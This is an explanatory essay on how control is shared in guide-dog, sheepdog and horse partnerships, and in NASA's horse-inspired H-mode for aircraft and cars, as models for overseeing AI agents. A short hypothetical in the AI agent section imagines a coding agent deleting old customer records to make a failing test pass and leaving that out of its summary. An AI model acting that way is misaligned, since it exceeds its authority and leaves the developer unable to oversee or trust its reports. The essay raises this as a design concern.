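# What working animals teach about sharing control with a partly autonomous agent

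## What is shared when a person works with an animal

People train and keep working animals to do jobs such as carrying a rider, herding sheep or leading a blind person through traffic. The person sets the task, but the animal sees, hears and decides a good deal without instruction, and sometimes refuses a request. People have relied on horses for thousands of years, while the first guide dog school opened in Germany during the First World War, for soldiers who had lost their sight. Engineers have been interested in these partnerships since at least 1990, because a machine that acts partly on its own raises the same problem of who decides what.

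A blind person and a guide dog share the work of crossing a street. The handler (the usual word for a person who works with a dog, used here for riders as well) judges the flow of traffic, and the dog watches for cars that break the pattern. *Seeing Eye Dogs*, a page by the American guide dog school The Seeing Eye, describes these duties. For example, the handler may hear traffic moving parallel to the crossing and say "forward" without noticing a car turning right on a red light. The dog notices the car and stays where it is until the way is clear.

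A guide dog can see a car that its handler cannot, but it does not know where the handler wants to go. The handler therefore delegates some judgment, leaving certain decisions to the dog while keeping the right to set the goal and to step in.

### Three levels of decision

Researchers who study driving and flying sort decisions into three levels by how far ahead they reach. *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear* (Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues, 2019) explains the levels with the example of two people carrying a table. The operational level, or control, is about how to move. The carriers keep the table off the floor and away from obstacles from moment to moment, and this level usually leaves the least time to correct a mistake. The tactical level, or guidance, is about which path to take. A third person who calls out "turn around" or "you first" is shaping the next manoeuvre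 at this level. The strategic level, or navigation, is about where to go, such as the group's earlier decision to take the table by bus to another city.

Flemisch and colleagues add a fourth layer, communication about the cooperation itself, which cuts across the other three. For example, a rider may shorten the reins only to change who decides the next turn, not to ask for one.

In all three partnerships the person keeps the top level. Below that, the arrangements differ quite a lot.

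Guide dog work divides tasks between person and animal most carefully. In *System Configuration and Navigation of a Guide Dog Robot*, Hwang, Xia and colleagues (2022) interviewed five handlers and three trainers, each with at least 11 years' experience, and walked blindfolded with four guide dogs. They found that the handler keeps a mental map, cues the turns and decides when to cross. Nolan, who works for the Canadian sight-loss charity CNIB, stresses how much handlers rely on sound for this, using it to work out where they are. The dog steers around obstacles on the pavement. One trainer told Hwang's team that it does this so smoothly that a handler can pass the same tree or fire hydrant for ten years without knowing it is there.

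The handler decides how to deal with larger obstacles. According to Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Guide Dog Class Lecture*, a dog that meets something blocking the whole path should lead the handler up to it, so that the handler can touch it and work out what it is. The dog should not make a 90-degree turn without a command, because the handler could lose track of which way they are facing. Dog and handler therefore share decisions at the tactical level. The dog may make a detour without the handler's approval unless it would disrupt the handler's mental map.

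Each partner needs to know immediately what the other is doing. In *Co-operative interactions between blind persons and their dogs*, Naderi, Miklósi and colleagues (2001) started from the view that guiding succeeds only if the two can synchronise their actions. The handlers Hwang's team interviewed attributed much of this coordination to the rigid harness handle, which transmits the dog's movement immediately, unlike a soft leash. When the dog stops, the handler stops.

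Hwang and colleagues later built the same division into a four-legged robot named Summer. Twenty times a second, its software projects 40 curved paths ahead and scores each one by its length and by how much of it crosses anything other than floor. The handler has two buttons on the handle. Pressing one makes the software favour paths on that side, so Summer turns when a safe path exists there. If an obstacle ahead gets too close, the robot stops. The handler's cue is thus one factor in the robot's decision, closer to a suggestion than an order. The team tested the robot indoors, at 0.7 metres per second, so the results cover obstacle avoidance but not street crossings.

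A shepherd delegates the work of moving sheep to a dog and directs it from a distance. In the sheepdog trials that *A Comprehensive Review of Shepherding as a Bio-inspired Swarm-Robotics Guidance Approach* (2019) describes, the handler starts at a post while the dog runs out to gather the sheep. The handler plans, chooses each command and, at the end, shuts the gate of the pen. A few short commands are enough because, as *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) explains, the dog makes the fine adjustments itself, varying the pressure it puts on the flock. Baynes-Rock describes the person as having the executive role and the dog as micromanaging the sheep.

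Keil (2015), in *Human-Sheepdog Distributed Cognitive Systems*, compares the handler to a parent helping a child through a task that is too hard for the child alone. But the dog never outgrows the help, and the handler must also recognise when the dog's own initiative will do better than a command. The handler supervises mostly by watching the effect of the dog's work rather than the dog itself. The American Kennel Club's *Building Your Handling Skills* tells handlers to watch the heads of the livestock, because someone watching the dog cannot time the commands properly.

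With a horse, the split of control can change during a single ride. *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction*, a NASA memorandum (Flemisch, Adams and colleagues, 2003), describes an imagined policeman riding through a crowded park. He can attend to other things because the horse avoids the trees and people by itself. On a loose rein, the horse picks its own path while the rider stays in physical contact. On a tight rein, as in dressage, the rider directs its movements closely. The memorandum suggests that these may be the two ends of a range. It also acknowledges that the park scene, which is meant to inspire designers, leaves out the substantial training that riding takes and the vigilance that horses need even on routine outings.

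Side by side, the three partnerships divide the work as follows.

| Partnership | What the human perceives | What the animal perceives | What the human decides | What the animal decides | How the human overrides | What the animal may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rider and horse | The map, the surroundings, the horse's movement through seat and reins | Obstacles and distant danger, in almost a full circle | Destination, route, how much freedom to give the horse | Footing and, on a loose rein, the path around obstacles | Takes a tight rein; stops the horse with reins, seat and voice | To press on where it is unsure: it may slow down and look for another way |
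| Shepherd and herding dog | The flock, where the heads are pointing, the gate or pen | The sheep at close range and what they are about to do | Where the flock goes, which command to give and when | Its exact position, and the pressure it puts on the sheep | Insists, or gives a new command; "that'll do" ends the work | Very little: it may balk at a command that would scatter the sheep, but the handler can insist |
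| Blind person and guide dog | Traffic noise, the remembered route, the dog's movement through the handle | Cars, obstacles on the ground and overhead, changes in level | Destination, turns, when to start crossing | The path around small obstacles; whether to stop, back up or speed up near a car | Gives a new cue, such as "curb" to finish a crossing | Any command that would put the handler in danger |

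### Handover, override and refusal

A handover is a change in who makes a given decision, from person to animal or from animal to person. A rider who loosens the reins to read a map lets the horse choose the path. A horse that is unsure where to go may start a handover itself by slowing down and trying to involve the rider again. A guide dog team can go through two handovers in a few seconds, such as when a car cuts in while they are halfway across a street. Guide Dogs for the Blind teaches students that the dog may stop, back up, hold its pace or hurry, that dogs differ in this, and that all of these responses are acceptable. The dog decides what to do during those seconds, while the handler offers only spoken praise and lets it keep watching the car. The handler can then say "curb" to set off again for the far side, after checking their bearings if the dog backed up in a curve.

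Engineers distinguish shared control, in which the human and the computer are active at the same time, from traded control, in which they take turns. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) quotes this distinction from earlier work by Sheridan and Verplank. A rider and a horse mostly share control, while a guide dog's response to a car is closer to a trade. Trading works well when the person has time to get back into the task, and badly when the machine's limits shift suddenly. Like many researchers, Abbink and colleagues hope that sharing avoids the known problems of trading, but they concede that solid evidence is missing.

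Their own definition of shared control also requires a task that either partner could do alone in ideal circumstances. Most animal partnerships don't meet this requirement. Keil's sheepdogs cannot complete a trial without the handler, and a guide dog doesn't know the way to a dentist it has never visited. Working animals are therefore better evidence about partners whose abilities differ than about a machine that could do the whole job itself.

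In an override, the human takes a decision back from the agent or stops it, which can succeed and still be a mistake. In *Interspecies perception*, Van Arsdale relays a demonstration that a handler named Damian gave for Keil. Damian deliberately gave the dog Whiskey a bad command, to circle clockwise around three sheep. By Damian's account, Whiskey held back but gave in when he insisted, and the sheep bolted as a result. Damian described Whiskey as objecting that the command was "a bad call", but that is his interpretation of how the dog moved.

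A refusal occurs when the agent declines to carry out a command. At a London crossing, the guide dog Quark refused to lead Amit Patel, who is blind, across the road, although no traffic was coming. Laughing Squid's *Guide Dog Refuses to Let Blind Handler Cross the Street* reports that a passer-by explained that a van was blocking the far side. Patel rightly waited, so that Quark would not learn that crossing towards a blocked exit is acceptable. A handler who cannot see what the dog sees often cannot tell on the spot whether a refusal is sound or mistaken, and Patel had confirmation only because the passer-by spoke up.

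Quark was acting on a standing objective, a goal that holds whatever the latest command is. A guide dog's standing objective is its handler's safety, and it has to cover many different dangers. Israel Guide Dog Center's *What Is Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) mentions a speeding car at a crosswalk and a large gap in front of a bus that the handler has told the dog to board. Trainers call it intelligent disobedience when the dog disobeys a command because obeying would defeat that objective.

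A horse also has a standing objective, though it comes from evolution rather than training. Horses evolved to notice predators and run from them, and a horse's care in avoiding obstacles protects the rider only when what is safe for the horse is also safe for the rider. A herding dog's objective is harder to identify, but if Damian read Whiskey correctly, it is something like keeping the sheep together.

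### The AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, while a person checks only some of them. Coding agents are a common example. A developer asks one to move a company's billing program to a new database and turns to other work. For several hours the agent reads files, edits them, runs tests and tries again when a test fails. The developer has chosen the destination, which is the new database. The agent chooses the path, meaning which files to change and in what order, and makes all the small movements, down to single lines of code.

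In the third hour, the agent may reach a decision the developer would have wanted to make, such as whether to delete old customer records that keep causing a test to fail. A guide dog at a blocked pavement brings the handler up to the obstacle. The agent might likewise ask, or it might find a way around and mention it in a summary at the end, or not mention it. The developer has no handle or rein through which to feel the agent hesitate. If the agent refuses an instruction because of something in a file the developer has never opened, the developer is in roughly the same position as Patel at the crossing. Riders, shepherds and blind people have arrangements for such situations, and the question is which of them would help a person oversee such an agent.

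## How horse and rider pass control back and forth

A rider can feel a horse hesitate because their bodies touch almost all the time. The rider's seat and legs rest against the horse's back and sides, and the reins run from the rider's hands to the bit, a bar in the horse's mouth. Horse and rider can signal each other through these points of contact, so they can change who decides the next step while they keep moving, often without a bystander noticing.

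### Signals in both directions

Riders use their legs mostly to get the horse moving, squeezing its sides to make it set off or speed up. They use the reins to slow the horse, turn it or change how it carries its head. They also use their seat, shifting their weight and posture in ways a trained horse treats as a cue, for example to slow down. They can add a few spoken words such as "whoa".

These signals differ a lot in force. McLean and Christensen (2017), in *The application of learning theory in horse training*, note that a rider can press only mildly with the seat, whereas pressure on the bit can be strongly unpleasant. If the seat cue regularly comes just before the rein, the horse learns to slow down from the seat alone. Laboratory research on other animals predicts that if a rider always uses both together, the horse will respond to neither one separately. Riders report that this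 doesn't happen, and McLean and Christensen suspect that each cue is at most weakened. Words have no built-in force, so "good boy" rewards a horse only after the horse has learned to connect it with something it already likes, such as food.

The horse communicates mainly through movements that the rider feels through the seat and reins, such as a change of pace, a stiffening back or a reluctance to step forward. The rider can also see the horse's ears. Alterisio, Baragli and colleagues (2018), in *Could the Visual Differential Attention Be a Referential Gesture?*, used ear direction to measure what a horse was attending to, and counted one ear pointed at each of two targets as divided attention. Muscle tension is a more urgent sign, because it rises when a horse is getting ready to run.

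When the horse changes its behavior, the rider has to work out why. A horse may slow down because it is tired or because it has noticed something on the path.

### Pressure and release

Riders teach most of their signals by applying pressure and then removing it. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, where "negative" means only that something is taken away. To get a young horse to walk from a halt, for example, the rider closes both legs lightly. If the horse doesn't move, the rider squeezes harder and keeps squeezing until it steps forward, then immediately relaxes both legs.

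The horse learns from the release of pressure which movement was right. From pressure alone it can learn only that something should change, and an untrained horse may try several things, including backing up. After enough repetitions, the horse learns that the light touch comes before a stronger squeeze, and it moves off before the squeeze comes. In *Effects of pre-conditioning on behavior and physiology of horses*, horses that repeated a five-metre walking task needed less rein pressure as the trials went on and tossed their heads less.

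Timing therefore matters more than strength. Riders should remove pressure at the onset of the correct response, according to the *ISES 10 training principles* of the International Society for Equitation Science (equitation science applies research on how animals learn to riding and horse training). A rider who releases the pressure two seconds late rewards whatever the horse is doing by then. The timing of the request matters too, because a horse can change what a leg is doing only while that leg is in the air. *The Contribution of Equitation Science to Minimising Horse-Related Risks to Humans* (Starling, McLean and McGreevy, 2016) counts four chances per stride at a walk, two at a trot and three at a canter.

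If the rider never releases the pressure, the horse gets used to it and stops responding. Riders then blame the horse, complaining of a "heavy mouth" or "lazy sides". Many riders also keep a light, steady pressure with the reins and legs, which they call contact. The horse has to ignore that pressure and respond to a slightly stronger one. McLean and Christensen think the shifting boundary between the two probably confuses horses, since nothing in nature resembles it.

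The pilot study *Voluntary Rein Tension in Horses When Moving Unridden in a Dressage Frame* measured how much rein tension horses chose for themselves. Without a rider, they settled at about 7.5 newtons, roughly the weight of three-quarters of a kilogram. With a rider, the same horses showed about five times as many conflict behaviours (signs of resistance or distress) per minute. The study links this to higher rein tension, but a rider also adds weight and leg pressure, so the reins may not be the only cause.

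Pressure and release can also work on people. If a horse kicks out at the farrier and the farrier steps back, the horse has removed an unwanted pressure and will probably kick again. The handler may not realize that this taught the horse to kick.

### From tight rein to loose rein

A well-trained horse keeps doing what the rider last asked for, which riders call self-carriage. The International Society for Equitation Science wants horses at every level of training to hold their gait, tempo, stride length, direction and posture until the rider gives a new signal. A rider who has to repeat the leg signal at every stride cannot attend to much else, and the horse soon learns to ignore the signal.

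Self-carriage means that a horse does much by itself even on a tight rein. A dressage rider may choose the bend of the neck and the length of each stride, but the horse still places its own feet and keeps its balance. As the rider lengthens the reins, they give fewer signals and leave more decisions to the horse. The rider might first stop correcting the stride while still steering, then give only a general direction, and finally let the horse pick its own way around a fallen branch. There is no fixed point along this range at which the horse takes over.

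A rider on a loose rein keeps almost all of their ability to take back control. Their seat and legs still touch the horse, so they can feel its speed and balance and make small corrections. The reins are still in their hand and take only a moment to shorten. The NASA memorandum by Flemisch and colleagues, who used the horse as a model for automated vehicles, gives the examples of Native Americans shooting buffalo from horseback and cowboys roping cattle, who briefly need their hands and eyes for something else.

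A carriage driver has less contact with the horse than a rider does. The driver sits behind the horse and cannot signal with seat or legs, so he or she relies much more on the reins and takes more care to maintain the feel of the horse through them. The German national federation's driving method, which Flemisch and colleagues describe, calls for a soft, elastic connection between hand and mouth at all times. The driver turns the horse by yielding the outside rein rather than pulling the inside one.

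How well a loose rein works also depends on what the horse can see. Despite its wide field of view, a running horse cannot see the ground directly in front of its feet, and it relies partly on what it saw several strides earlier. A rider who turns sharply at speed may therefore send the horse over ground it has not looked at, which is a reason to give directions early.

When an unsure horse slows down, it hands a decision back to the rider, who feels the change of pace through the seat and has more time to decide whether to shorten the reins. However, Flemisch and colleagues give no measurements of how reliably horses do this.

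### Cutting competitions

Cutting is a sport that grew out of ranch work. A rider takes a horse into a herd of cattle, separates one cow and then leaves the horse to keep that cow from rejoining the herd. The cow dodges from side to side and the horse moves to block it. Each pair has two and a half minutes, and judges score the run between 60 and 80 points.

The National Cutting Horse Association's *Official Handbook of Rules & Regulations* (2026) requires riders to keep a loose rein. While choosing and separating the cow, the rider may steer as much as necessary. Once the cow is clear of the other cattle and the rider is no longer driving it forward, the rider must release the horse by lowering the rein hand to its neck. From then on, judges deduct points if the rider helps the horse.

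| What the judge sees | Points deducted |
|---|---|
| The rider uses the reins to direct the horse, or visibly cues it in any way | 1 each time |
| The reins are tight enough to attract the judge's attention | 1 for each cow, taken off at the end of the run |
| The rider's toe, foot or stirrup touches the horse's shoulder | 1 each time |
| The rider's second hand touches the reins, except to straighten them | 3 |
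| The rider spurs the horse in the shoulder | 3 each time |
| The rider stops work at a moment the rules do not allow | 3 |
| The cow gets back to the herd | 5 |
| The horse quits the cow | 5 |

Penalties for small interventions add up quickly. In one of the handbook's worked examples, a rider has separated a cow but keeps tension on the reins while the cow trots several feet across the arena. The rider then stops the horse and reins it back towards the cow before letting go. The rider loses three points, one for holding on, one for the stop and one for the turn.

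The judge also scores how the pair responds when a second cow wanders back past the working horse. The pair earns credit if the horse stays with the original cow without the rider's help. If the rider expects the horse to switch and reins it to prevent this, the judge takes off one point. If the horse does switch, the judge takes off five points, and one more if the rider then reins it back.

Suppose that reining always prevents a switch. A rider who distrusts the horse and reins early then loses one point for certain, while one who waits risks losing five. On the penalties alone, reining is the better choice only if the chance of a switch is above one in five, and the credit for leaving the horse alone raises that threshold somewhat. So the rules let a rider step in, but the rider needs a fairly good reason.

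Judges treat hesitation similarly. They deduct one point if a horse pauses when the cow moves, turns late and recovers without help, but six if it quits and the rider has to rein it back. A rider who acts too early won't find out whether the horse would have recovered on its own.

The rules also restrict when the rider may take control back. The rider ends work on a cow by lifting the rein hand or taking the other hand off the saddle horn, and may do so without penalty when the cow has stopped, turned away, backed up, fallen or got behind the mounted helpers. A rider who stops while the cow is coming at the horse loses three points. Both handovers in cutting therefore have a visible sign and a suitable moment, which handovers in ordinary riding often lack.

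A clean score shows only that the judge didn't see the rider direct the horse. A rider can still shift weight or tighten a leg, and horses pick up cues that people don't know they are giving, as Clever Hans, the horse that supposedly could count, did. The setting is also easy in some respects, since the arena has fences, the task never changes during a run, and four mounted helpers keep the cattle in place. Cutting is good evidence that a horse can make fast decisions within a narrow job, but little evidence of how a horse would behave on an unfamiliar road.

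### Do horses ask people for help?

In *Domestic horses send signals to humans*, Ringhofer and Yamamoto (2016) tested whether a horse that cannot solve a problem turns to a person. They worked with eight thoroughbreds, aged 6 to 19, from the riding club at Kobe University in Japan. Each horse had a student caretaker it knew well.

The caretaker first stood outside the horse's paddock for one minute, reading and ignoring the horse, and left. An assistant then showed the horse a carrot and put it in a covered bucket that the horse could not get into. The caretaker, who had not seen this, came back and read for another minute. The researchers compared the horse's behaviour in the first and last minutes. In one control condition the assistant stroked the horse instead of hiding a carrot, and in another the caretaker did not come back. Each horse went through each condition once.

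When a carrot was hidden and a caretaker was present, the horses spent much more time looking at and touching the caretaker in the last minute than in the first (p < 0.001 for both). Neither behaviour increased significantly without a carrot. With a carrot but no caretaker, the horses stood near the buckets and looked at them. So the horses were not simply greeting a familiar person, and their response to out-of-reach food depended on whether the caretaker was there.

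A second experiment with the same horses varied what the caretaker knew. The caretaker either stood beside the assistant and watched the carrot go into the bucket or was away. The horses later touched and looked at the caretaker for longer if the caretaker had been away (p = 0.006 for touching, p < 0.001 for looking).

Ringhofer and Yamamoto suggest that horses may keep track of what a person has seen. They tested only eight horses, with one trial in each condition, which is little evidence for such a large conclusion. The informed caretaker had also just spent half a minute near the horse, which might have made the horse less interested when they returned. The researchers think this unlikely because the horses were watching the assistant with the carrot. There is better evidence that a stuck horse turns to a person who might help. Alterisio and colleagues also found that when food was out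 of reach, horses most often pointed one ear at the people and the other at the apparatus.

But readiness to ask for help may make a horse worse at solving problems alone. Lesimple, Sankey and colleagues (2012), in *Do Horses Expect Humans to Solve Their Problems?*, gave horses a chest to open and found that those more interested in people did worse at opening it by themselves. This is a correlation, so poor problem-solvers could instead be learning to look for help. Either way, a rider should not assume that the horse that asks most often also decides best alone.

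The horses in these experiments were not being ridden, and they wanted food. A ridden horse that slows at a fork in the path has a different problem and cannot easily touch its rider or turn to face them. The experiments make it more plausible that such a horse is seeking the rider's help, but they don't show that it is.

### How the partnership fails

The simplest failure is to tell the horse to go and stop at the same time. A nervous rider may grip with the legs, which signals the horse to speed up, and pull on the reins, which signals it to slow down. The horse cannot obey both, and neither pressure goes away when it tries. According to a poster by the International Society for Equitation Science (2017), clashing cues inhibit each other and the horse gradually stops responding. The horse may instead react more dangerously. Starling and colleagues argue that a confused horse, if also agitated,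 may try bolting, bucking, rearing or shying.

Some of the confusion comes from how people ride. Dressage riders often use the reins to slow the horse, to turn it and to make it arch its neck, so a tighter rein can mean any of the three. The society advises riders to give each signal only one meaning and never to apply signals for different responses at the same time. This advice fits what researchers know about animal learning, but Starling and colleagues concede that few studies have tested these principles individually.

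Riders also contradict themselves without meaning to. When one hand moves, the other may copy it, or both arms may stiffen, and the horse feels a second instruction. In *Teaching Direction Control in Horse Riding* (Blignault, Buys and colleagues, 2026), five riders who had trouble communicating with their horses took four one-hour lessons on such problems. All five improved. The study had no comparison group, and the programme's designer taught every lesson, so it gives only a first indication that the training works. Perhaps more telling, each rider had already had three to eight instructors and still had these problems.

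Inconsistent signals can also start a problem that keeps getting worse. Flemisch and colleagues relay a riding teacher's description of a "spiral of increasing tension", in which a horse that is handled inconsistently becomes more rigid and may start to ignore its rider. If the rider responds by pulling harder and still doesn't release at the right moment, the horse has even less reason to listen. According to the teacher, more precise signals end the spiral because they let the horse understand what the rider expects, and both gradually relax.

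Shying and bolting are harder to deal with. A horse shies when it jumps sideways from something that startles it, and bolts when it runs off out of the rider's control. A prey animal usually loses little by fleeing from something harmless, but ignoring a real threat could be fatal. Horses also learn these reactions quickly. McLean and Christensen give the example of a horse that swerves when a dog jumps out of the bushes and afterwards shies at the smallest movement in similar places. Running away is also rewarding, because it takes the horse further from what frightened it.

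A badly frightened horse may not respond at all to the signals its rider would use to take over. Starling and colleagues explain that its attention narrows to the danger and the escape route, and that it may run into fences or people. A mildly unsure horse may slow down, but a panicking one speeds up. This limits what a rider can safely delegate, because taking back control is least reliable when the horse panics and the rider most needs to do it.

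In *Characteristics of equestrian accidents and injuries leading to permanent medical impairment*, Stigson and Klingegård (2024) calculated from insurance claims that riders in Sweden suffered 8.98 injuries per 1,000 registered members of the national equestrian federation per year. Falls accounted for 84% of the accidents. Because members ride for very different amounts of time, the rate doesn't measure risk per hour in the saddle. It also doesn't separate falls after a horse bolted from those in which the rider simply lost balance.

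Riding takes long training and constant attention. Blignault and colleagues report that many riders still lack basic control of speed and direction after years of lessons. A loose rein frees the rider's hands and some of their attention, but a rider reading a map still has to notice when the horse's ears fix on a flapping plastic bag and its back stiffens, and shorten the reins before the horse starts to run.

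## Aircraft and cars designed to handle like a horse

By the 1980s, many airline pilots could no longer tell what their autopilots were doing. Researchers who studied cockpits at the time heard pilots ask, "What is it doing now?" A rider can feel what a horse is about to do, and in 2003 Flemisch and colleagues at NASA proposed that designers could reduce pilots' confusion by making automated vehicles handle more like horses. They called the idea the H-metaphor.

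### Pilots who lost track of the automation

In *Application of the H-Mode, a Design and Interaction Concept*, Goodrich, Flemisch and colleagues describe three ways of controlling a modern airliner. The pilot can steer by hand, set a heading, height and speed on the autopilot panel, or type a whole route into the flight management system. All three can control part of the flight at the same time, and the automation sometimes changes mode without a command. Manufacturers made these problems worse by adding each new function as a separate box.

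Typed commands also allow mistakes that are hard to notice. The crew of American Airlines flight 965 entered a waypoint (a named point on a route) unrelated to where they meant to go before the plane crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. Goodrich and colleagues argue that such errors are more likely when pilots must translate a place into letters and numbers instead of pointing at it.

Pilots had also lost information that used to reach them through their hands. On some airliners, including those made by Airbus, springs hold the stick in place, so a pilot feels only their own push. The stick doesn't move when the autopilot turns the aircraft or when the other pilot steers. Similarly, a rider couldn't feel the horse's head move through the reins if they were attached to the saddle instead of the bit.

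A pilot who only monitors the automation is badly prepared to take over. Flemisch and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. Airlines kept flights safe by training pilots intensively and repeatedly. The NASA team therefore advised against giving the same kind of automation to people with less training, which would include most drivers.

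Recent driving research points to the same problem. In the simulator study *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), people paid more attention to their surroundings when they drove manually than when the car drove itself. *When Context Dominates* (2026) cites evidence that drivers who passively monitor for long periods become less vigilant and react more slowly when they have to take over. But De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, mention studies in which automation improved drivers' awareness, probably because drivers with a reason to stay attentive could use the mental capacity this freed to watch the road.

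### A stick that moves under the hand

Flemisch and colleagues contrasted the policeman on horseback in their park scene with a cyclist, who has to stop to read a map. They wanted a vehicle that would give its user the policeman's freedom to do this while moving, and still keep them informed.

They did not propose a copy of a horse, a vehicle with a horse's temperament, or one that would routinely travel without a human operator. They thought it was too early to expect a machine as capable as a horse. They also warned that earlier cockpit automation had caused problems its designers never intended, so engineers should study from the start how people use the new kind.

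NASA and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) then developed a working version, the H-mode. Its main component is an active stick, which contains motors. When the automation turns the aircraft, the motors move the stick, and a pilot holding it feels the turn. When the pilot pushes the stick, the software treats the force as a sign of what the pilot wants.

On a loose rein, the automation carries out a defined task, such as following a published route, and the pilot can adjust it with light pressure on the stick. During a landing, for example, a small push changes the point on the runway that the aircraft is aiming for. The pilot switches to a tight rein by keeping firm pressure on the stick, and then decides each movement while the software only keeps the aircraft stable.

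Handing control back takes a few more steps. The pilot first steers towards something on the display, such as the start of a holding pattern. The software highlights the pattern to show that it can fly it, and the pilot accepts with a "yes" signal. The stick then feels different, so the pilot can tell by touch that the automation has the lead. The designers worked out such signals by having a colleague play the automation from behind a curtain, using a second stick linked to the first.

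The pilot and the automation can also disagree. If the pilot is flying towards a hazard on a tight rein, the software pushes the stick away from the hazard. The pilot can feel this force and override it; otherwise, the aircraft changes course. Goodrich and colleagues suggest that the software should resist less once the pilot has clearly shown that they know about the hazard and want to continue, because the software may be missing information.

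The NASA team also wanted a vehicle to move to a safe state, for example by stopping, when it had no direction from its user. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so at the height where a pilot must decide whether to land, the H-mode breaks off the approach unless the pilot confirms that it is safe to continue. Such checks could also reveal that a pilot has lost consciousness. Goodrich and colleagues give the example of a Learjet whose crew became incapacitated in 1999 while flying the golfer Payne Stewart.

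For the same reason, they limited how far ahead a pilot could program the flight. Having to start each major turn keeps the pilot involved but makes the aircraft less convenient to fly. Designers of software agents face a similar choice when they decide how often an agent should stop for approval.

### An experiment with 24 pilots

*Towards an Improved Pilot-Vehicle Interface for Highly Automated Aircraft* (Schutte, Goodrich and Williams, 2012) describes a test of a simplified version in a desktop simulator. The pilot steered towards the next straight segment of the route and pulled a trigger on the stick, and the software kept the aircraft on that segment. At the end of the segment, the software stopped steering and the pilot had to make the turn by hand.

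The 24 participants were private and other non-airline pilots, all men, with 50 to 300 hours of flying time. Each spent 12 hours in the study over two days and flew four flights between airports on a fictional island. They used the haptic system (one that communicates through touch), manual control, and full automation, in which they only monitored the flight. While flying, they looked for dots on a screen and added pairs of two-digit numbers. In one flight, the researchers switched off the automation without an alert.

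| | Full automation | Haptic system | Manual control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the pilot did | Monitored the flight | Made each turn, then pulled the trigger | Steered throughout |
| Average time to notice the failure | 117.0 seconds | 26.4 seconds | No automation to fail |
| Standard deviation of that time | 116.78 seconds | 7.44 seconds | No automation to fail |
| Pilots who preferred it for flying alone | 6 | 15 | 3 |
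| Pilots who preferred it with the extra tasks | 7 | 16 | 1 |

All the pilots noticed the failure, but those using the haptic system noticed it much sooner on average. They also reported less mental demand and effort than under manual control.

The researchers tested awareness more directly with a standard method, in which they froze the simulation and asked pilots what was going on. Pilots answered 149 of 224 questions correctly with the haptic system and 138 of 224 with full automation, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.29). They rated their own awareness of the flight's progress higher with the haptic system, but not their awareness of position or heading. Schutte and colleagues suggest that the test may have had too few questions to detect a difference. It is also possible that the haptic system helped pilots notice this particular failure without making them much more aware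 in general.

The failure result is uncertain. The reported statistics imply only 16 failure flights, probably eight with each system. With full automation, the standard deviation was as large as the average, so some pilots must have noticed the failure fairly quickly while others took several minutes. Schutte and colleagues report a significant difference (p < 0.05), but with eight flights each, a version of their test that allows the spread to differ between systems gives a p-value of about 0.06.

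Pilots also discovered the failure differently in the two conditions. With full automation, the aircraft stayed in a turn and flew in circles, and the pilot had to notice that the turn had gone on too long. With the haptic system, the pilot finished the turn, pulled the trigger and found that the software did not take over. This is partly what the designers intended, since a person who regularly works with the automation has more chances to discover that it has stopped. However, the experiment doesn't show how quickly pilots would notice a failure halfway along a straight segment, when the haptic system requires no input from them.

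The paper also describes its pilots' qualifications inconsistently. The abstract describes them as instrument-rated, meaning qualified to fly without seeing outside, but the method section describes them as certified only for visual flight. The difference matters because instrument training teaches pilots to cross-check their displays. Either way, they had far less experience than the airline crews whose confusion prompted the design. *Piloted Evaluation of the H-Mode, a Variable Autonomy Control System*, an earlier NASA evaluation, found that the H-mode remained useful in a simulator that reproduced turbulence and cockpit motion.

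### Drivers who keep a hand on the controls

The German team tried the same idea in cars. For *Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation* (2008), Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues had ten people drive a simulated car with an active stick. On a loose rein, strong forces kept the car in its lane, but the driver still had to add a little force in curves. Under full automation, drivers could take their hands off the stick, and they completed 35.2 extra tasks on average, compared with 6.6 when driving manually.

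At the end of each person's last run, the automation failed in a curve. All five drivers under full automation left the road, while all five on a loose rein stayed on it, although some briefly crossed into the opposite lane. The researchers urged caution because the results were preliminary and they had not yet analysed them statistically. De Winter and colleagues later described the failure as silent, but a warning sound had accompanied it, so the drivers who left the road did so despite an alert.

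In *Towards cooperative guidance and control of highly automated vehicles*, Flemisch, Bengler and colleagues (2014) compare the H-mode with Conduct-by-Wire, a design in which the driver selects whole manoeuvres from a special interface. They explain that the H-mode lets driver and car cooperate on both the path and the movements, while Conduct-by-Wire mainly concerns the path.

Car makers have since sold a simpler form of shared steering to the public. Many new cars can keep to the centre of a lane and hold their distance from the car ahead, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. In some, the driver can move the car to one side of the lane without switching off the assistance, while in others the assistance stops as soon as the driver steers. Researchers call the first kind cooperative steering.

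The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, surveyed 1,260 owners of such cars. The Ford and Nissan systems were cooperative at the time, while those from Tesla and General Motors were not. For *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) showed the owners videos of an empty road, a large pickup and trailer driving close to the lane line, and the same pickup swerving in and out of its lane. They asked the owners what they would do with the assistance switched on.

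Owners of cooperative systems were 26% more likely to say they would steer to one side when passing the steady pickup, and 29% more likely when passing the swerving one. They were also less likely to say they would keep both hands off the wheel, by 40% with the steady pickup and 48% with the swerving one. On the empty road, the two groups hardly differed in their use of hands.

Few owners of any brand said they would pass the swerving pickup hands-free (9% of Tesla owners, 11% of General Motors owners, 7% of Ford owners and 3% of Nissan owners), so the percentages for hands-free driving seem larger than they are. The owners were also reporting intentions, and they may behave differently on a real road.

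Another difficulty is that the owners had chosen their cars. Mueller and colleagues adjusted for how often people drove hands-free and how they would steer without assistance, but drivers who like to be involved may still prefer certain brands. The systems also differed in other ways. For example, Nissan and Tesla required hands on the wheel, while Ford and General Motors allowed hands-free driving on some roads.

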